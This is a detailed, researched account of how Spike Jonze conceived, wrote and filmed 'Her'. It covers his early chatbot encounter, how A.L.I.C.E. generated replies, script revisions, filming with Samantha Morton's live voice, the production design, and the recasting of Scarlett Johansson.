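# How Spike Jonze Conceived, Wrote and Made "Her"

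## The chatbot exchange that gave Jonze the idea

"Her" (2013) is an American science-fiction romance and the first feature film that Spike Jonze wrote by himself. Jonze made his name with music videos for Björk, the Beastie Boys and R.E.M. before he moved on to features. Charlie Kaufman wrote the first two, "Being John Malkovich" (1999) and "Adaptation" (2002). Jonze wrote the third, "Where the Wild Things Are" (2009), with the novelist Dave Eggers, adapting Maurice Sendak's picture book. *Spike Jonze’s Soulful, Searching Sci-Fi Romance Her* (2013), a festival review from the Motion Picture Association, took "Her" as proof that he could manage without Kaufman or Eggers.

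The film is set in a comfortable Los Angeles of the near future. Theodore Twombly (Joaquin Phoenix), whose marriage is ending, writes intimate letters for people who can't write their own. He buys a new, artificially intelligent operating system, which names itself Samantha. She is never seen, and Scarlett Johansson provides her voice, having replaced Samantha Morton after filming. Theodore and Samantha fall in love. But she learns far faster than he does, and he discovers that she is talking to thousands of other people and loves hundreds of them. In the end, she and the other operating systems leave for somewhere she can't explain to him.

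Annapurna Pictures financed the film and Warner Bros. distributed it, according to the university film site Mapping Contemporary Cinema. "Her" closed the New York Film Festival on October 12, 2013, and opened in American cinemas that December. It received five Academy Award nominations, including Best Picture, and Jonze won the Oscar for original screenplay.

Jonze traced the idea to a short exchange with a chatbot about ten years earlier. He gave the most colorful account in February 2014 to Sophie Monks Kaufman (2014), in *Spike Jonze*, an interview for the British magazine Little White Lies. He had seen a link to a website where people could exchange instant messages with an artificial intelligence. He asked it why it was so fat, and it replied that this wasn't a very nice thing to say. He typed that it was true, and it kept answering. For about 20 seconds he had what he called "this buzz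 of her being funny."

The buzz soon wore off. At the New York festival's press conference, Jonze said that the conversation soon "devolved" and that the program "was just parroting things it had heard before" (transcribed in Balfour 2013, *Spike Jonze, Joaquin Phoenix, Amy Adams, Rooney Mara and Olivia Wilde*). He still called it a clever program, a milder verdict than his 2026 warning about "manipulative" chatbot design (Gizmodo, *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind ‘Her,’ Warns of ‘Manipulative’ AI Chatbot Design*).

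Jonze is the only witness to the exchange, and he told the story while promoting the finished film, but the outline of his account hardly changed. He said he came across the chatbot online, typed to it, felt a thrill, and then saw its limits. In 2013 he repeatedly said this had happened about ten years earlier, and in a Reddit question session he wrote that it was almost ten. That suggests around 2003, though people often say "ten years" when they haven't checked.

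The accounts barely conflict on whether an article or a link took him there, since in Balfour's transcript he describes an article that linked to the chat. They differ more on how long the thrill lasted. At the Toronto festival in September 2013, he told an audience that it lasted about twenty seconds, according to Uproxx's *Spike Jonze shows clips from new film ‘Her’*. Later that month, in an interview for The Guardian's *Spike Jonze on Jackass, Scarlett Johansson's erotic voice and techno love* (2013), he said it lasted "a couple of minutes." By February he was again saying 20 seconds.

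Jonze's accounts differ most on what he typed. Only Monks Kaufman, in Little White Lies, reports the insult. In New York he recalled small talk, which The Playlist's *NYFF* recorded: hello, how are you, a little tired, oh, that's too bad. In the Guardian interview he described an exchange of greetings followed by teasing and "getting mocked," so he probably didn't invent the rude part for Little White Lies five months later, although no one can confirm the exact wording. He also told The Guardian that the program was "not a him or her, it's just typing," but in Little White Lies he calls it "she," which may be a habit from years of work on Samantha.

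Some of the agreement between these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Motion Picture Association, Balfour and The Playlist were all reporting the same answer from a single press conference. Each kept different parts of it. SBS's *Her*, an Australian interview from January 2014, probably repeats that October answer too, since Jonze tells the story in nearly the same words and order, down to the closing remark about using the idea to write a love story.

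Jonze didn't always mention the chatbot. When FilmLinc Daily's *Spike Jonze on “Her” Femininity and His Vision of the Future* (2013) asked in August what had inspired the film, he said there were many aspects to it, and talked about how much of his day went through technology and the "buzz" of getting a text. This one short answer is weaker evidence than his later ones. But he used the same word for the feeling the chatbot gave him, which suggests that the chatbot was one of several sources of that feeling.

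Jonze never said for certain which chatbot it was. He said it "may have been called Alice Bot" in Balfour's transcript and was "something like AliceBot" in The Playlist's, and he told Monks Kaufman it "might have been Alicebot". On Reddit he said he couldn't remember the exact name.

### How A.L.I.C.E. produced a reply

Alicebot, also called A.L.I.C.E. (Artificial Linguistic Internet Computer Entity), is a chatbot that the computer scientist Richard Wallace put online in 1995. It won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-seeming program, in 2000 and 2001. Wallace writes in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* that it had about 41,000 entries, called categories. Each category paired a pattern of words a user might type with a reply, called a template. The program found a pattern that fit the input and printed the matching template. It did not analyze grammar and had no model of the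 world.

In one of Wallace's examples, the pattern HELLO has the template "Hi there!" Categories for HI, HOWDY and HOLA redirect the program to HELLO, so one stored answer covers all of them. A pattern can also contain an asterisk, which stands for any words the user types there. DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS matches a question about Socrates or anybody else. Its template shortens the question to WHO IS followed by the name, and the program looks that up as if the user had typed it.

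Suppose the author of such a bot had stored the pattern WHY ARE YOU SO * with the template "That's not a very nice thing to say." (This category is invented, but it follows Wallace's rules.) When Jonze types his question, the program ignores capitals and punctuation, matches the first four words, lets the asterisk absorb "fat," and prints the line. The word "fat" plays no part in the choice of reply, and "Why are you so kind?" would get the same one. But to the person at the keyboard, the program seems to have understood an insult, taken mild offense and kept its dignity.

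A.L.I.C.E.'s wit came from its author, Wallace. Clive Thompson's 2002 New York Times profile of him, *Approximating Life*, credits him with "thousands of sharp one-liners" and quotes him comparing the work to writing drama. When asked whether it could fly, A.L.I.C.E. replied, "Only in my dreams." In the 1990s Wallace ran a camera that strangers could steer over the internet, and when it broke down they typed insults like "You're stupid" at it. He wondered what would happen if the camera could talk back, and set out to write a program with comebacks for irritable users. If Jonze did insult A.L.I.C.E., Wallace had prepared it for that kind of remark.

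The same design explains the collapse. Wallace held that most casual talk is "stateless," meaning that a good reply needs only the line just before it. A.L.I.C.E. could store a topic label and a few facts, such as the user's name, and a category could take account of the program's own last sentence, but otherwise the program did not keep track of the conversation. "Well, it's true" would start a new search, and any reply that fit would do so mostly because the phrase is common. When nothing specific matched, the program used noncommittal lines that Wallace had written to suit almost anything, and most people would notice after a few of them.

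A file of real categories by Wallace (2001) includes one for when the bot's last line ended in "who." The bot then answers any input with "Ha ha very funny," followed by the user's name. This is presumably for knock-knock jokes, and the bot gives the same reply even if the punch line makes no sense.

Jonze saw through A.L.I.C.E. faster than some users did. According to the New York Times profile, the average conversation had grown from three or four exchanges to 20, and some users chatted for hours. People who came across the program without knowing what it was took it for a person. Jonze knew what to look for because the article that led him there had told him he would be talking to a machine.

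In Toronto, Uproxx reported, Jonze said of the program that "the more people who talked to it, the smarter it got." This was only indirectly true of A.L.I.C.E., because a person had to write its new replies. The program logged the inputs for which it had no specific reply. Wallace, or another person in the role he called botmaster, went through the log and wrote answers, beginning with the most common inputs. More visitors meant a better list of what people tend to say, and Wallace considered that list his one real advance on ELIZA, the imitation therapist of 1966, which had only about 200 categories. He reckoned that some 40,000 replies would cover 95 percent of what people typed.

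Wallace wrote that many users fed the bot false information to sabotage it, so he deliberately kept a person involved to sort the good material from the bad.

Jonze's description counts slightly against A.L.I.C.E. being the bot he met. A program that improves with every conversation and repeats "things it had heard before" sounds like one that stores its users' sentences and repeats them, whereas A.L.I.C.E. repeated lines its authors had written. Jonze may have used a different program, but more likely he was describing A.L.I.C.E. loosely from memory, since Alicebot is the only name he ever offered and he had no reason to study how it worked.

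### What he may have read

Jonze didn't name the article or where it appeared, but A.L.I.C.E. was in the news at about the right time. The International Herald Tribune (2001) quoted Wallace in a piece on "chatterbots". Thompson's profile, published in the New York Times Magazine on July 7, 2002, described a website where thousands of people a day went to talk to the program. That week aridg, a reader of the technology site Slashdot, pointed others to the profile in a post titled *N.Y. Times Magazine Chats With ALICE Bot Creator*. Slashdot then put its readers' questions to Wallace and published his answers as *Alicebot Creator Dr. Richard Wallace Expounds*, a headline that included the name Jonze half remembered.

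Any of these could be the article, and so could one that nobody has connected with the film. The profile calls ELIZA a program that could only "parrot" the lines its maker had fed it, and Jonze used the same verb in New York, but people have always said that about chatbots. His memory of sending instant messages to an address also fits A.L.I.C.E. Wallace lists a version of the software for AOL Instant Messenger, by a programmer named Vlad Zbarskiy, among the projects that began in 2000 or soon after. But the software was free and anyone could use it to put up their own bot, so the one Jonze insulted may have been a different bot built on the same software.

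### The "Electric Dreams" comparison

Some people who heard about "Her" suspected that the idea came instead from "Electric Dreams" (1984), a romantic comedy in which a man's home computer becomes infatuated with the woman he loves. In Rotten Tomatoes' *Perchance to Electric Dream* (2014), the interviewer told Jonze that a friend, judging only by the trailer, had said he "ripped off" the older film. Jonze answered that he hadn't seen it. He said that people had been bringing it up for a few months, and that he had to ask what happened in it.

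We have only Jonze's word for that, but the charge that he borrowed from "Electric Dreams" is weak anyway. He asked whether it was the one where the man has a relationship with an artificial being, and the interviewer said not really. The computer in that film is the man's rival, whereas Samantha is the one Theodore loves, and the chatbot story explains that premise without an older film. The interviewer pointed out a closer similarity to "Blade Runner" (1982), in which an examiner asks an artificial human about his mother, much as the setup program in "Her" asks Theodore about his. Jonze seemed surprised. He acknowledged that other films had been on his mind, but said he hadn't set out to make "an A.I. movie."

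Then he borrowed the interviewer's phone and called the friend to complain. She told him she had meant it as a compliment, since "Electric Dreams" was one of her favorite films.

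## Writing the script as a love story

Jonze did nothing with the idea for a long time after his exchange with the chatbot. He told the Los Angeles Times' *Oscars 2014* (2014) that he probably wouldn't have continued if the idea had gone no further than a man having a relationship with a program. He could write it once he gave the program a mind. At the New York press conference that Balfour transcribed, he described imagining a man with "an entity like that, but with a fully formed consciousness," and wondering what would happen if the relationship were real.

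A.L.I.C.E. could not want anything from Jonze, so a story about it could only have been about him. Because Samantha is conscious, she can want things, get hurt and outgrow Theodore, which means he can lose her. Jonze wrote on Reddit that he had approached her as a "fully sentient and conscious being" with her own needs, insecurities and doubts.

His dates for this second start agree fairly well. He told the Los Angeles Times in February 2014 that he had begun thinking about the idea more deeply about five years earlier, so around 2009. According to Uproxx, he said in Toronto that he started making notes while finishing "Where the Wild Things Are," which came out in October 2009. He told SBS that he was "definitely making notes for this movie" when he made "I'm Here," a short film that premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2010.

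"I'm Here" is a 31-minute love story about two robots in Los Angeles, paid for by Absolut Vodka. Sheldon, a shy robot with a head like an old desktop computer, falls for the more reckless Francesca. As she keeps getting damaged, he gives her his arm, then his leg, and finally the rest of his body, leaving only his head in her lap. Jonze had just spent five years on one film and wanted to work fast. He called the shorts he made that year sketches, and later told The Guardian that they were like pencil drawings next to the "large oil paintings" of his features.

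In both "I'm Here" and "Her," the audience has to accept an artificial being's love as real. But Sheldon and Francesca are both machines, so neither has to wonder what the other is. Jonze said in Toronto that he had wanted the short to capture the feeling of falling in love in your early twenties, whereas Theodore is getting divorced. If the notes for "Her" began during "Where the Wild Things Are," Jonze already had the idea in mind when he made "I'm Here" and tried some of it out there. People sometimes credit the short with reviving the idea instead.

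Jonze wrote the first draft in five months. In September 2013 he said he had been working on the film for almost three years, or since late 2010. Actors were joining the cast in the second half of 2011, so he probably wrote the draft between those dates. Apple released Siri, its voice assistant, in October 2011, and Jonze said in Toronto that at first it felt as if Apple had "stolen our thunder."

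### Getting everything in

Jonze wrote the script alone, but he had learned his method from other writers, mainly Charlie Kaufman. Jonze produced Kaufman's first film as a director, "Synecdoche, New York" (2008), and at one stage was going to direct it himself. He told SBS that Kaufman had set out to put everything he was thinking and feeling at the time into that script, and that he himself had tried to do the same with "Her." This meant leaving in contradictions, such as the belief that technology both brings people together and keeps them apart. Jonze did not think he had to resolve that contradiction before he could write.

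A writer who tries to include everything can easily stall. Jonze was helped by a second lesson, from the months he had spent in a room with Dave Eggers working on "Where the Wild Things Are." According to a Time profile from around the release of "Her," Eggers taught him to accept imperfection, keep writing and fix it later.

Jonze also discussed the story with other people. Time reported that he went through much of it with David O. Russell, who had directed him in "Three Kings." The clothing designer Humberto Leon heard it in installments as he and Jonze walked home from kung fu class in Tribeca. David Fincher, who lent Jonze office space, gave his opinion, as did Kaufman and the filmmaker and writer Miranda July. Karen O, the singer of the Yeah Yeah Yeahs, told the Los Angeles Times that the premise hadn't shocked her because it seemed "up your alley." Jonze sent her the script for notes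 soon after he finished it.

It's hard to tell how much any of these friends changed, because neither the newspaper nor the magazine connects a particular scene with a particular adviser. The architect Liz Diller's influence is easier to trace. In Balfour's transcript, Jonze recalls visiting her while he was still writing and asking what the future could look like. She asked whether his was utopian or dystopian. He had only a notion that it would have the colors of Jamba Juice, the smoothie chain. Her question made the setting concrete for him, as a city with good food, good weather and every convenience, where loneliness is worse because people seem to have all they need. Time tells the same story about an unnamed set designer, and adds that Jonze paused before he chose utopia.

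Some of Jonze's ideas came from books. According to Time, a key tenet of the film is the British philosopher Alan Watts's idea that people cause themselves pain by believing in permanence, for example by trying to be the same person they were yesterday. Watts also appears in the story as an artificial mind that Samantha and other operating systems have modeled on him.

Jonze also read Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who has long predicted that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He says in *Spike Jonze on getting to know Her* (Press and Appearances, 2013) that he "made a lot of notes about artificial intelligence" and watched TED talks in which scientists explained how the brain works. Jonze started with this research, but he and his team then cared less about scientific accuracy than about what suited the relationship, according to *Spike Jonze imagines the future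 of artificial intelligence* (Iezzi, 2013).

Jonze deliberately left some dialogue out of even the finished script. He told the director Nicole Holofcener, in a December 2013 interview for Interview magazine, that he wrote about 20 flashbacks to Theodore's marriage without set dialogue. For each, he wrote what the moment was about and what the couple were discussing, and let Phoenix and Rooney Mara, who plays the wife, come up with the words. He had heard that Terrence Malick worked this way.

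Phoenix also influenced the written scenes. He and Jonze read the script aloud and stopped after each scene to talk. Jonze said Phoenix never asked for a change, but it was obvious when he didn't believe something. Jonze would keep asking him what felt wrong, then go away and rewrite it.

### The music Samantha writes

Letting everything into a script produces scenes with too much in them. In Vulture's *The Toughest Scene I Wrote*, Jonze picked one from about two thirds of the way through the film, when Theodore and Samantha are on a roof. She tells him she is writing a piece of music, and he asks what it's about. Jonze changed her answer completely about five times, and he thought they had redone the scene about twelve times, counting variants.

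In the first version, Samantha is writing about dark matter because she relates to it. Dark matter is invisible, and astronomers know of it only from its gravitational pull on things they can see. Similarly, Theodore can't see Samantha and knows her by her effect on him. The audience has to understand this physics before the scene can move them, though Jonze said it was probably the simplest answer he had written up to then. Arcade Fire, the Canadian band that scored the film, composed something suitably complex, and Jonze shot the scene despite its difficulty.

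In the second version, Samantha wants to empathize with everybody on Earth, knowing each person well enough to see the world as they do. This draft puts the population at 14 billion, about twice the real figure in 2013. A human has only one subjective view, but by "triangulation" from 14 billion of them, Samantha could get close to an objective one, much as a surveyor fixes a point by sighting it from several places.

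Jonze found this interesting but too complicated for the scene. It also seems a bad thing for Samantha to tell her boyfriend, because Theodore asks about a piece of music and learns, more or less, that one person's way of seeing isn't enough for her.

Jonze eventually identified a similar problem. He wanted the scene to show how connected the couple were, but also to introduce the ambition and intellectual growth that would pull Samantha away from Theodore. He moved her growth to the next scene, a double date on Catalina Island, where she talks about the freedom of not having a body. The rooftop scene then only had to convey the couple's closeness, and Jonze could easily say that the music was about a photograph of them together. In the finished film, the music takes the place of a photograph because Samantha has no body to photograph. Arcade Fire had been writing a new piece for each new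 answer, and this time they wrote a simpler, more emotional one.

The idea of the 14 billion partly survives in Samantha's many other loves at the end of the film, which are a smaller version of the same wish. On Reddit, Jonze related the idea to human relationships. He wrote that we never fully know how even the people closest to us see the world, and that Theodore's uncertainty about what Samantha is resembles this.

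He had a similar problem with "The Moon Song," the ukulele tune that Theodore and Samantha make up together in another scene. Karen O, who wrote it, told the Los Angeles Times that her early version was a little too bittersweet. She and Jonze revised the lyrics by email until "a million miles away" meant that the lovers were far from everyone else, not from each other. Jonze described his contribution as "more of the sweet, less of the bitter," but he still liked the faint hint that Samantha would leave.

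### Intimacy or technology

While promoting the film, Jonze often told interviewers that it wasn't really about technology, though he was firmer about this in some interviews than in others. In August 2013 he told FilmLinc Daily that it was "mostly a relationship movie." In Toronto the next month, the director Kelly Reichardt asked whether he was afraid of technology or in love with it. He answered that he didn't know, and that the way people live with technology was "only part of that story." He was firmest with the New York Times, saying that technology brings people closer in some ways and drives them apart in others, "and that's not what this movie is about." The Writers Guild of America's *101 Greatest Screenplays of the 21st Century* repeats that remark.

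His sharpest exchange was with Audie Cornish of NPR (2013) that December. When she asked about the film's larger themes, he objected that her questions were "more intellectual" and "only half the story." He told her, "I think you're editing half of your reaction out." Though irritated, he still granted that the ideas were the other half. He said the film does touch on modern life, but is also about a yearning to connect and the things inside people that prevent it, which have probably existed for as long as people have.

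The rooftop scene is better evidence for Jonze's view than any of these statements, because he had to give up two ambitious ideas about what a machine's mind might be like and chose a photograph of a couple instead. Theodore's marriage also supports Jonze's view. In one of the clips Jonze showed in Toronto, Theodore tells Samantha that he and his wife grew up together, and talks about how hard it is when two people grow apart. Samantha later grows away from him in the same way, so the film shows this happening in a marriage between two people as well as with a computer.

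But Jonze exaggerated when he said in Press and Appearances' *Operating system with heart powers Her* (2014) that he had "always" been writing a relationship movie. By his own account, the idea was about a man and a program for about the first five years. In *Why Her will dominate UI design even more than Minority Report*, van Hemert (2014) writes that Jonze realized the film was about people only after studying Kurzweil and other futurists, a few weeks into making it. That is probably too late, given when Jonze himself said the change happened, but in both accounts he discovered the film's subject after he had started working on the idea. Also, if he followed Kaufman's method and put in everything on his mind, including technology, then the film is partly about technology.

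The plot also depends on Samantha being an operating system, because a human girlfriend could outgrow Theodore but couldn't hold thousands of other conversations while talking to him.

Technologists saw a film about their work. In Wired, Van Hemert predicted that it would influence user interface design. Kurzweil's review, *Our personal AI companions of the future*, took its core idea to be that software "can — will — be believably human and lovable." In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" as the company introduced GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to aloud. Many listeners thought one of its voices sounded like Johansson, who had turned down OpenAI's requests to use hers, and the company withdrew it within days. These responses are better evidence of what people in the industry wanted from the film than of what Jonze meant, since an engineer can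 admire Samantha's interface and ignore the breakup.

In June 2026 Jonze spoke in New York at Vibecon, a conference held by Replit, whose product lets people make software by describing it to an AI. Gizmodo reported that he found it awkward when people praised the "incredible user interface" he came up with. He said he had wanted the audience to feel that Samantha had autonomy, and that to him today's chatbots resemble her only "on the surface." He called AIs that pretend to be human "manipulative" and said children need to grow up knowing that a chatbot, however convincing and seductive, is "still just a system, an incredible system of pattern recognition."

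Jonze had already written on Reddit that Samantha was a conscious being with needs of her own. That supports the explanation he gave 13 years later, though hindsight could have shaped it, especially after so many comparisons with ChatGPT. At the time of the earlier comments, he was asking more open questions about real machines. "Is artificial intelligence less than our intelligence?" he wondered in Press and Appearances' *Spike Jonze interview* (2014).

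Jonze briefly raises in the script the possibility that worries him now. In another of the Toronto clips, Theodore's friend Amy has made friends with an operating system and says she first thought they had bonded so quickly because "they were made that way, but I don't think so." The story proves her right, because Jonze needed Samantha's feelings to be real for the film to be a love story. "Her" therefore starts from the premise that an AI has feelings, which Jonze denies is true of chatbots. Someone who builds a product to resemble Samantha can copy her warmth and her jokes, but the film doesn't show how to give it feelings.

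Jonze used AI to animate a collage for a nightmare sequence of about half a minute in "The Tiger," a short film he made for Gucci in late 2025 with the Dutch director Halina Reijn. He found the experiment interesting, but he also told the Vibecon audience that AI "gives you the illusion that you're really making something" because it works so quickly, and that writing takes time and struggle. He said that working with AI is solitary and that he wanted to protect collaboration with other artists.

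## Filming with Samantha Morton as the unseen voice

Jonze filmed "Her" in Los Angeles and Shanghai in 2012. The following summer he told FilmLinc Daily that the biggest challenge was telling a love story in which one of the lovers "isn't on-screen." He had written Theodore for Joaquin Phoenix and traveled to Los Angeles to give him the script. When Miller, of Seattle Weekly, said it was pleasant to see Phoenix smile for once, Jonze said that this was why he had cast him. He believed he could put a camera on Phoenix's face and Phoenix would "represent both his and Samantha's characters."

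Phoenix still needed somebody to talk to. Jonze told Holofcener that he had recorded the voice parts for "Where the Wild Things Are" before the shoot. For "Her," he had Samantha Morton, a British actress who had starred in "Synecdoche, New York," perform the part of Samantha live.

Morton came to the set every day of the two-month shoot and spoke her lines from a soundproof box, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joaquin Phoenix and Spike Jonze connect to 'Her'*. Time describes the box as black plywood, "4-by-4" (presumably feet) and very uncomfortable-looking. She and Phoenix each had the other's voice in their ear. Jonze told Monks Kaufman that the box was in another room, and SBS reports that he wanted the actors physically separate, so they worked without seeing each other.

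This suited the story, because Theodore also hears Samantha through an earpiece. It also let Phoenix and Morton act together. With a recording, Phoenix would have had to fit his pauses around lines that never changed, but Morton could hear him hesitate and wait for him, or come in early. In an NPR interview carried by the member station WFDD, Jonze said of Phoenix that "a lot of what he did was listen to her." He told Monks Kaufman that they shot the film like a love story between two people who happened not to be in the same room, rather than like a special-effects movie.

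Morton gave her account in August 2026 on the podcast Happy Sad Confused. *Samantha Morton reveals how she feels about being replaced by Scarlett Johansson* reports that she recalled working on the script with Jonze, then performing in a black padded "phone box" and from the trunk of a car. Her Samantha was English. According to *Atriz de A Odisseia conta como perdeu papel para Scarlett Johansson* (Cierro, 2026), she also said that she spoke the lines in real time so that Phoenix could play the scenes with her. Losing the role still makes her sad, but she called her time with Phoenix "really special."

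Morton was looking back 14 years, but the phone box she describes sounds very much like the one in Time, and padding would help soundproof it. Only she mentions the trunk, which she presumably used when the crew was filming somewhere the box couldn't go. Her work on the script is harder to assess, because Jonze rewrote Samantha's part after he recast it.

Phoenix was less forthcoming at first. Asked at the New York press conference in October 2013 about acting opposite someone who wasn't physically there, he said that actors are always walking around the house talking to themselves, so it wasn't that different. In Balfour's transcript, he adds that his only concern was trying "to feel natural to something that wasn't there." Film at Lincoln Center took the remark about actors talking to themselves as a joke. Film Comment's *Film of the Week* took the idea of acting to empty space more literally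 and admired Phoenix for "bouncing off" it.

In November, a Los Angeles Times reporter asked Phoenix what he thought of the decision to recast Morton's part. Phoenix turned on him and asked how long he had been doing this job. Ten days later, Phoenix called the reporter to explain that Morton still mattered to the film, even though her voice is not in it. "She was my partner," he said, and he gave her as much credit as himself for creating Theodore.

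Jonze had been saying similar things all autumn. He called Morton's contribution "huge" in New York, and at a Los Angeles festival in November he said she had given Phoenix a lot to work from, according to In Contention's *'Her' Q&A* (2013). He told NPR that "her DNA is still really in the film." Phoenix's call is better evidence, because Jonze had good reason to be generous about an old friend he had let go, while Phoenix had acted opposite her and went out of his way to call.

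### One face and a small crew

Jonze also limited the number of people around Phoenix, allowing no more than six on the set for the scenes with Samantha. Phoenix told the Los Angeles Times that it's harder to sit in your apartment talking to someone when 30 people are around you and one of them is asking for the Doritos. He told Time that Jonze gave his notes almost in a whisper. Jonze said he wanted the audience to feel they were seeing "a part of somebody's life that's almost embarrassing to see."

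Jonze kept the set even smaller for the flashbacks to Theodore's marriage, which he had written without dialogue. He told Holofcener that on those days he was in the house with only Phoenix, Rooney Mara, the cameraman and a sound operator, while everybody else waited on the street around the corner. In the middle of a scene he might tell Phoenix to chase Mara out to the backyard, and the camera would follow. Phoenix couldn't do this with Morton because they could interact only through conversation.

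Directors usually film a conversation from both sides and cut between the two faces. Hoyte van Hoytema, the Dutch cinematographer, told Below the Line that he couldn't do this on "Her" because he had no other actor whose reactions he could show. He told the Los Angeles Times, as quoted in Sell.do's *Everything You Wanted to Know About Spike Jonzes Her*, that the film's many close-ups were partly "us forced into a corner." The intimacy was lost when he moved the camera back from Phoenix.

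To find enough variety in the shots, van Hoytema and Jonze sat in the locations before filming and photographed possible shots, with the first assistant director standing in for Phoenix. They also decided to treat Samantha as a human being seeing the world for the first time. Van Hoytema connected this idea to the film's light, and he used some old-fashioned lenses without the usual anti-reflective coating so that bright light would flare across the picture.

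*Her* was Jonze's first feature shot on a digital camera. He wanted long takes, and a digital camera can keep running when a film camera would need reloading, which must have helped two actors whose scenes were mostly talk. No Film School's *How Cinematographer Hoyte Van Hoytema Made 'Her' Beautiful* (2014) quotes another reason, which van Hoytema gave to the cinematographers' guild magazine. Theodore's apartment has a bright city outside its windows at night. If the crew had lit the room strongly, they would have had to darken the whole exposure, and the city would have faded. The digital camera was sensitive enough for van Hoytema to light Phoenix with a few small, dim LEDs and keep the real view behind the actor.

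### Why nobody sees Samantha

Samantha has no face, though a company that could build her could surely have given her one on a screen. Asked why at the New York press conference, Jonze said he liked the idea of her existing "more in the ether" and in Theodore's heart and psyche. He told SBS that "love and relationships take place a lot in your head already." Theodore's situation is less strange than it sounds, since people in love with someone they can see also spend much of their time with an imagined version of that person.

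The decision was less simple than that explanation suggests, because Jonze did film a body for Samantha. Eric Zumbrunnen, one of the film's editors, told the Los Angeles Times in another interview quoted by Sell.do that they had hired a woman other than Morton to appear as Samantha the way Theodore imagined her. The camera showed the back of her head or followed her as she moved away, but never showed her face.

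The editors tried these shots in different ways for months. Then they showed the footage to people, and concluded from some of the reactions that a visible Samantha "makes the movie smaller" and that it was better for everyone to imagine her for themselves. They cut all the shots.

Olivia Wilde, who plays Theodore's blind date, made the same argument in New York, saying that if Jonze had defined Samantha, he would have stopped people from creating her for themselves. Jonze seems to have known from the start that Samantha would have no face, but he didn't give up on showing the rest of her until the editing.

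When Theodore and Samantha have sex, the screen goes black, so the audience can't see him either. Time's reporter guessed that this lasted more than a minute. The blackout wasn't in the script but was added during editing, and Jonze said nobody quite knew how it would work until they watched it with an audience.

Monks Kaufman asked Jonze whether he had named the character Samantha as a tribute to Morton. Jonze said it was "kind of a coincidence," as was Amy Adams playing a woman called Amy, and then wondered if he was psychic. Two such coincidences in a small cast are a little surprising, but both names are common, and he had no obvious reason to hide a compliment to a friend.

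### A comfortable place to be lonely

Because Samantha is invisible, the film had to fill the screen with Theodore and the city around him. Jonze wanted the city to be pleasant because loneliness would hurt more there, and he described the mood to Monks Kaufman as "pop melancholy." He told FilmLinc Daily that everything in the real world was already getting nicer, and that "even McDonald's uses nice wood now."

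The architect Liz Diller had helped Jonze settle on this future by asking if it was a utopia or a dystopia. Her firm, Diller Scofidio + Renfro, had worked on the High Line, the park on an old elevated railway in New York, and on the renovation of Lincoln Center. Diller had gone to film school before she became an architect, and Jonze liked that she thought about storytelling. The Motion Picture Association credits the firm with helping to create the film's look, but Jonze says that Diller offered some ideas and doesn't say that the firm designed anything.

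Jonze told The Wall Street Journal that he had the name of the smoothie chain Jamba Juice in his notes before he started writing the script, and that he meant the chain's colorfulness and cleanness. K.K. Barrett, who has designed all of Jonze's features, also took it as a description of the society, calling it "convenient, comfortable, healthy, and available." But Barrett didn't entirely accept the word utopia. In the Motion Picture Association's *Production Designer K.K. Barrett on Creating Her's Beautiful Future*, he says that people in this world have everything they want except a way to get close to each other, stay close and trust each other. In TheWrap's *'Her' Designer*, he says that everything was supposed to be cozy, but people could still feel estranged.

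Barrett started with photographs that suggested emotions, including a book by Rinko Kawauchi, a Japanese photographer of quiet moments in everyday life, and left the architecture for later. ArchDaily's *INTERIORS* (2014) quotes his reason for not making the future look strange: "The future is also someone's present, our character's present." He mostly removed things, starting with noisy signs and traffic. Casey Storm, the costume designer, did the same with clothes, banning denim, baseball hats, ties and belts. Storm thought an audience would notice an odd new hat at once, but couldn't quite say what was different about a world without jeans.

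Theodore's home was a real apartment with glass on two sides. Barrett added walls, natural wood and discreet lights, put a handmade quilt on the bed, and gave the computer monitor a wooden frame like a picture frame. He left the place partly unpacked because Theodore has just come out of his marriage and isn't ready to have people over. Barrett and Jonze decided that everyone in this city has a nice apartment, so Barrett didn't worry about how a letter writer could afford one.

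The film's city needed to be taller and denser than Los Angeles. According to SBS, Jonze first wanted to film among the skyscrapers of Shanghai, but he didn't have a studio's money, so he shot mostly in Los Angeles and spent only two weeks in China. Barrett remembers looking at several cities before they settled on Shanghai for the big exteriors. Both accounts may be right, if Jonze had Shanghai in mind and Barrett went to check the alternatives. They found the best buildings in Pudong, Shanghai's financial district, combined them with Los Angeles, and left out anything that showed the location was China.

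Pudong also has a circular walkway raised above the street, which let the crew film pedestrians without showing any cars. Barrett wanted to avoid cars because they would have tied the film to a particular period, and he couldn't afford to build a hundred futuristic ones. More importantly, he thought a film about human contact should put people on trains, because a car puts a barrier between the driver and other people. Jonze therefore gave the film's Los Angeles an excellent subway, which he admitted to FilmLinc Daily took some suspension of disbelief. He also put parks on the roofs. Barrett says that when the crew got to Shanghai, they learned that China already had a policy of doing that.

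Van Hoytema was new to Jonze; Lance Acord had shot the director's earlier features. Jonze said he hired van Hoytema partly for his "feminine sensibility," by which he meant the sensitivity of his work. Van Hoytema's main contribution to the color was to avoid blue. He told Uproxx that removing a primary color would make the remaining ones richer and give the film unity, since asking for "warm" colors doesn't tell anyone which colors to use. He also said science fiction uses blue for technology so often that audiences read it as modern, an association he wanted to counteract. He used shades of red instead in the clothes, walls, furniture and lighting.

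The crew kept removing blue after the shoot. Lewars, who worked on the film's post-production, told Below the Line that they "drained a lot of the blue out" and kept even the flashbacks very warm.

Barrett told the Los Angeles Times, in an interview quoted in Hazlitt's *Lonely Palette*, that he and Jonze had banned green on "Where the Wild Things Are" and then slipped some in. On "Her" they banned blue but allowed it in one scene. They couldn't do much about the sky over Los Angeles, so they tried to keep blue off the ground.

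## Replacing Morton with Johansson during editing

When Jonze finished filming in 2012, he had a complete performance of Samantha by Morton. The following spring he began recording the part again with Scarlett Johansson. Her name appeared on the film's cast list in May 2013, the first hint of a change, according to The A.V. Club's *Spike Jonze's new movie downloads Scarlett Johansson update to replace Samantha Morton*. On June 21 Vulture reported that Johansson had replaced Morton, and Jonze explained why in an email to the site.

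In the email, which also appears in /Film's *Scarlett Johansson Replaces Samantha Morton In Spike Jonze's 'Her'*, Jonze called the recast "pretty normal" for him, part of a "not-quite-painless-for-everyone-involved" way of discovering what a movie is. He wrote that Morton had been amazing on the set, and that he realized only when editing started that the film needed something "different from what Samantha and I had created together." He said he loved her and hoped they would make lots of things together in the future. /Film remarked that this didn't explain much about how the two performances differed.

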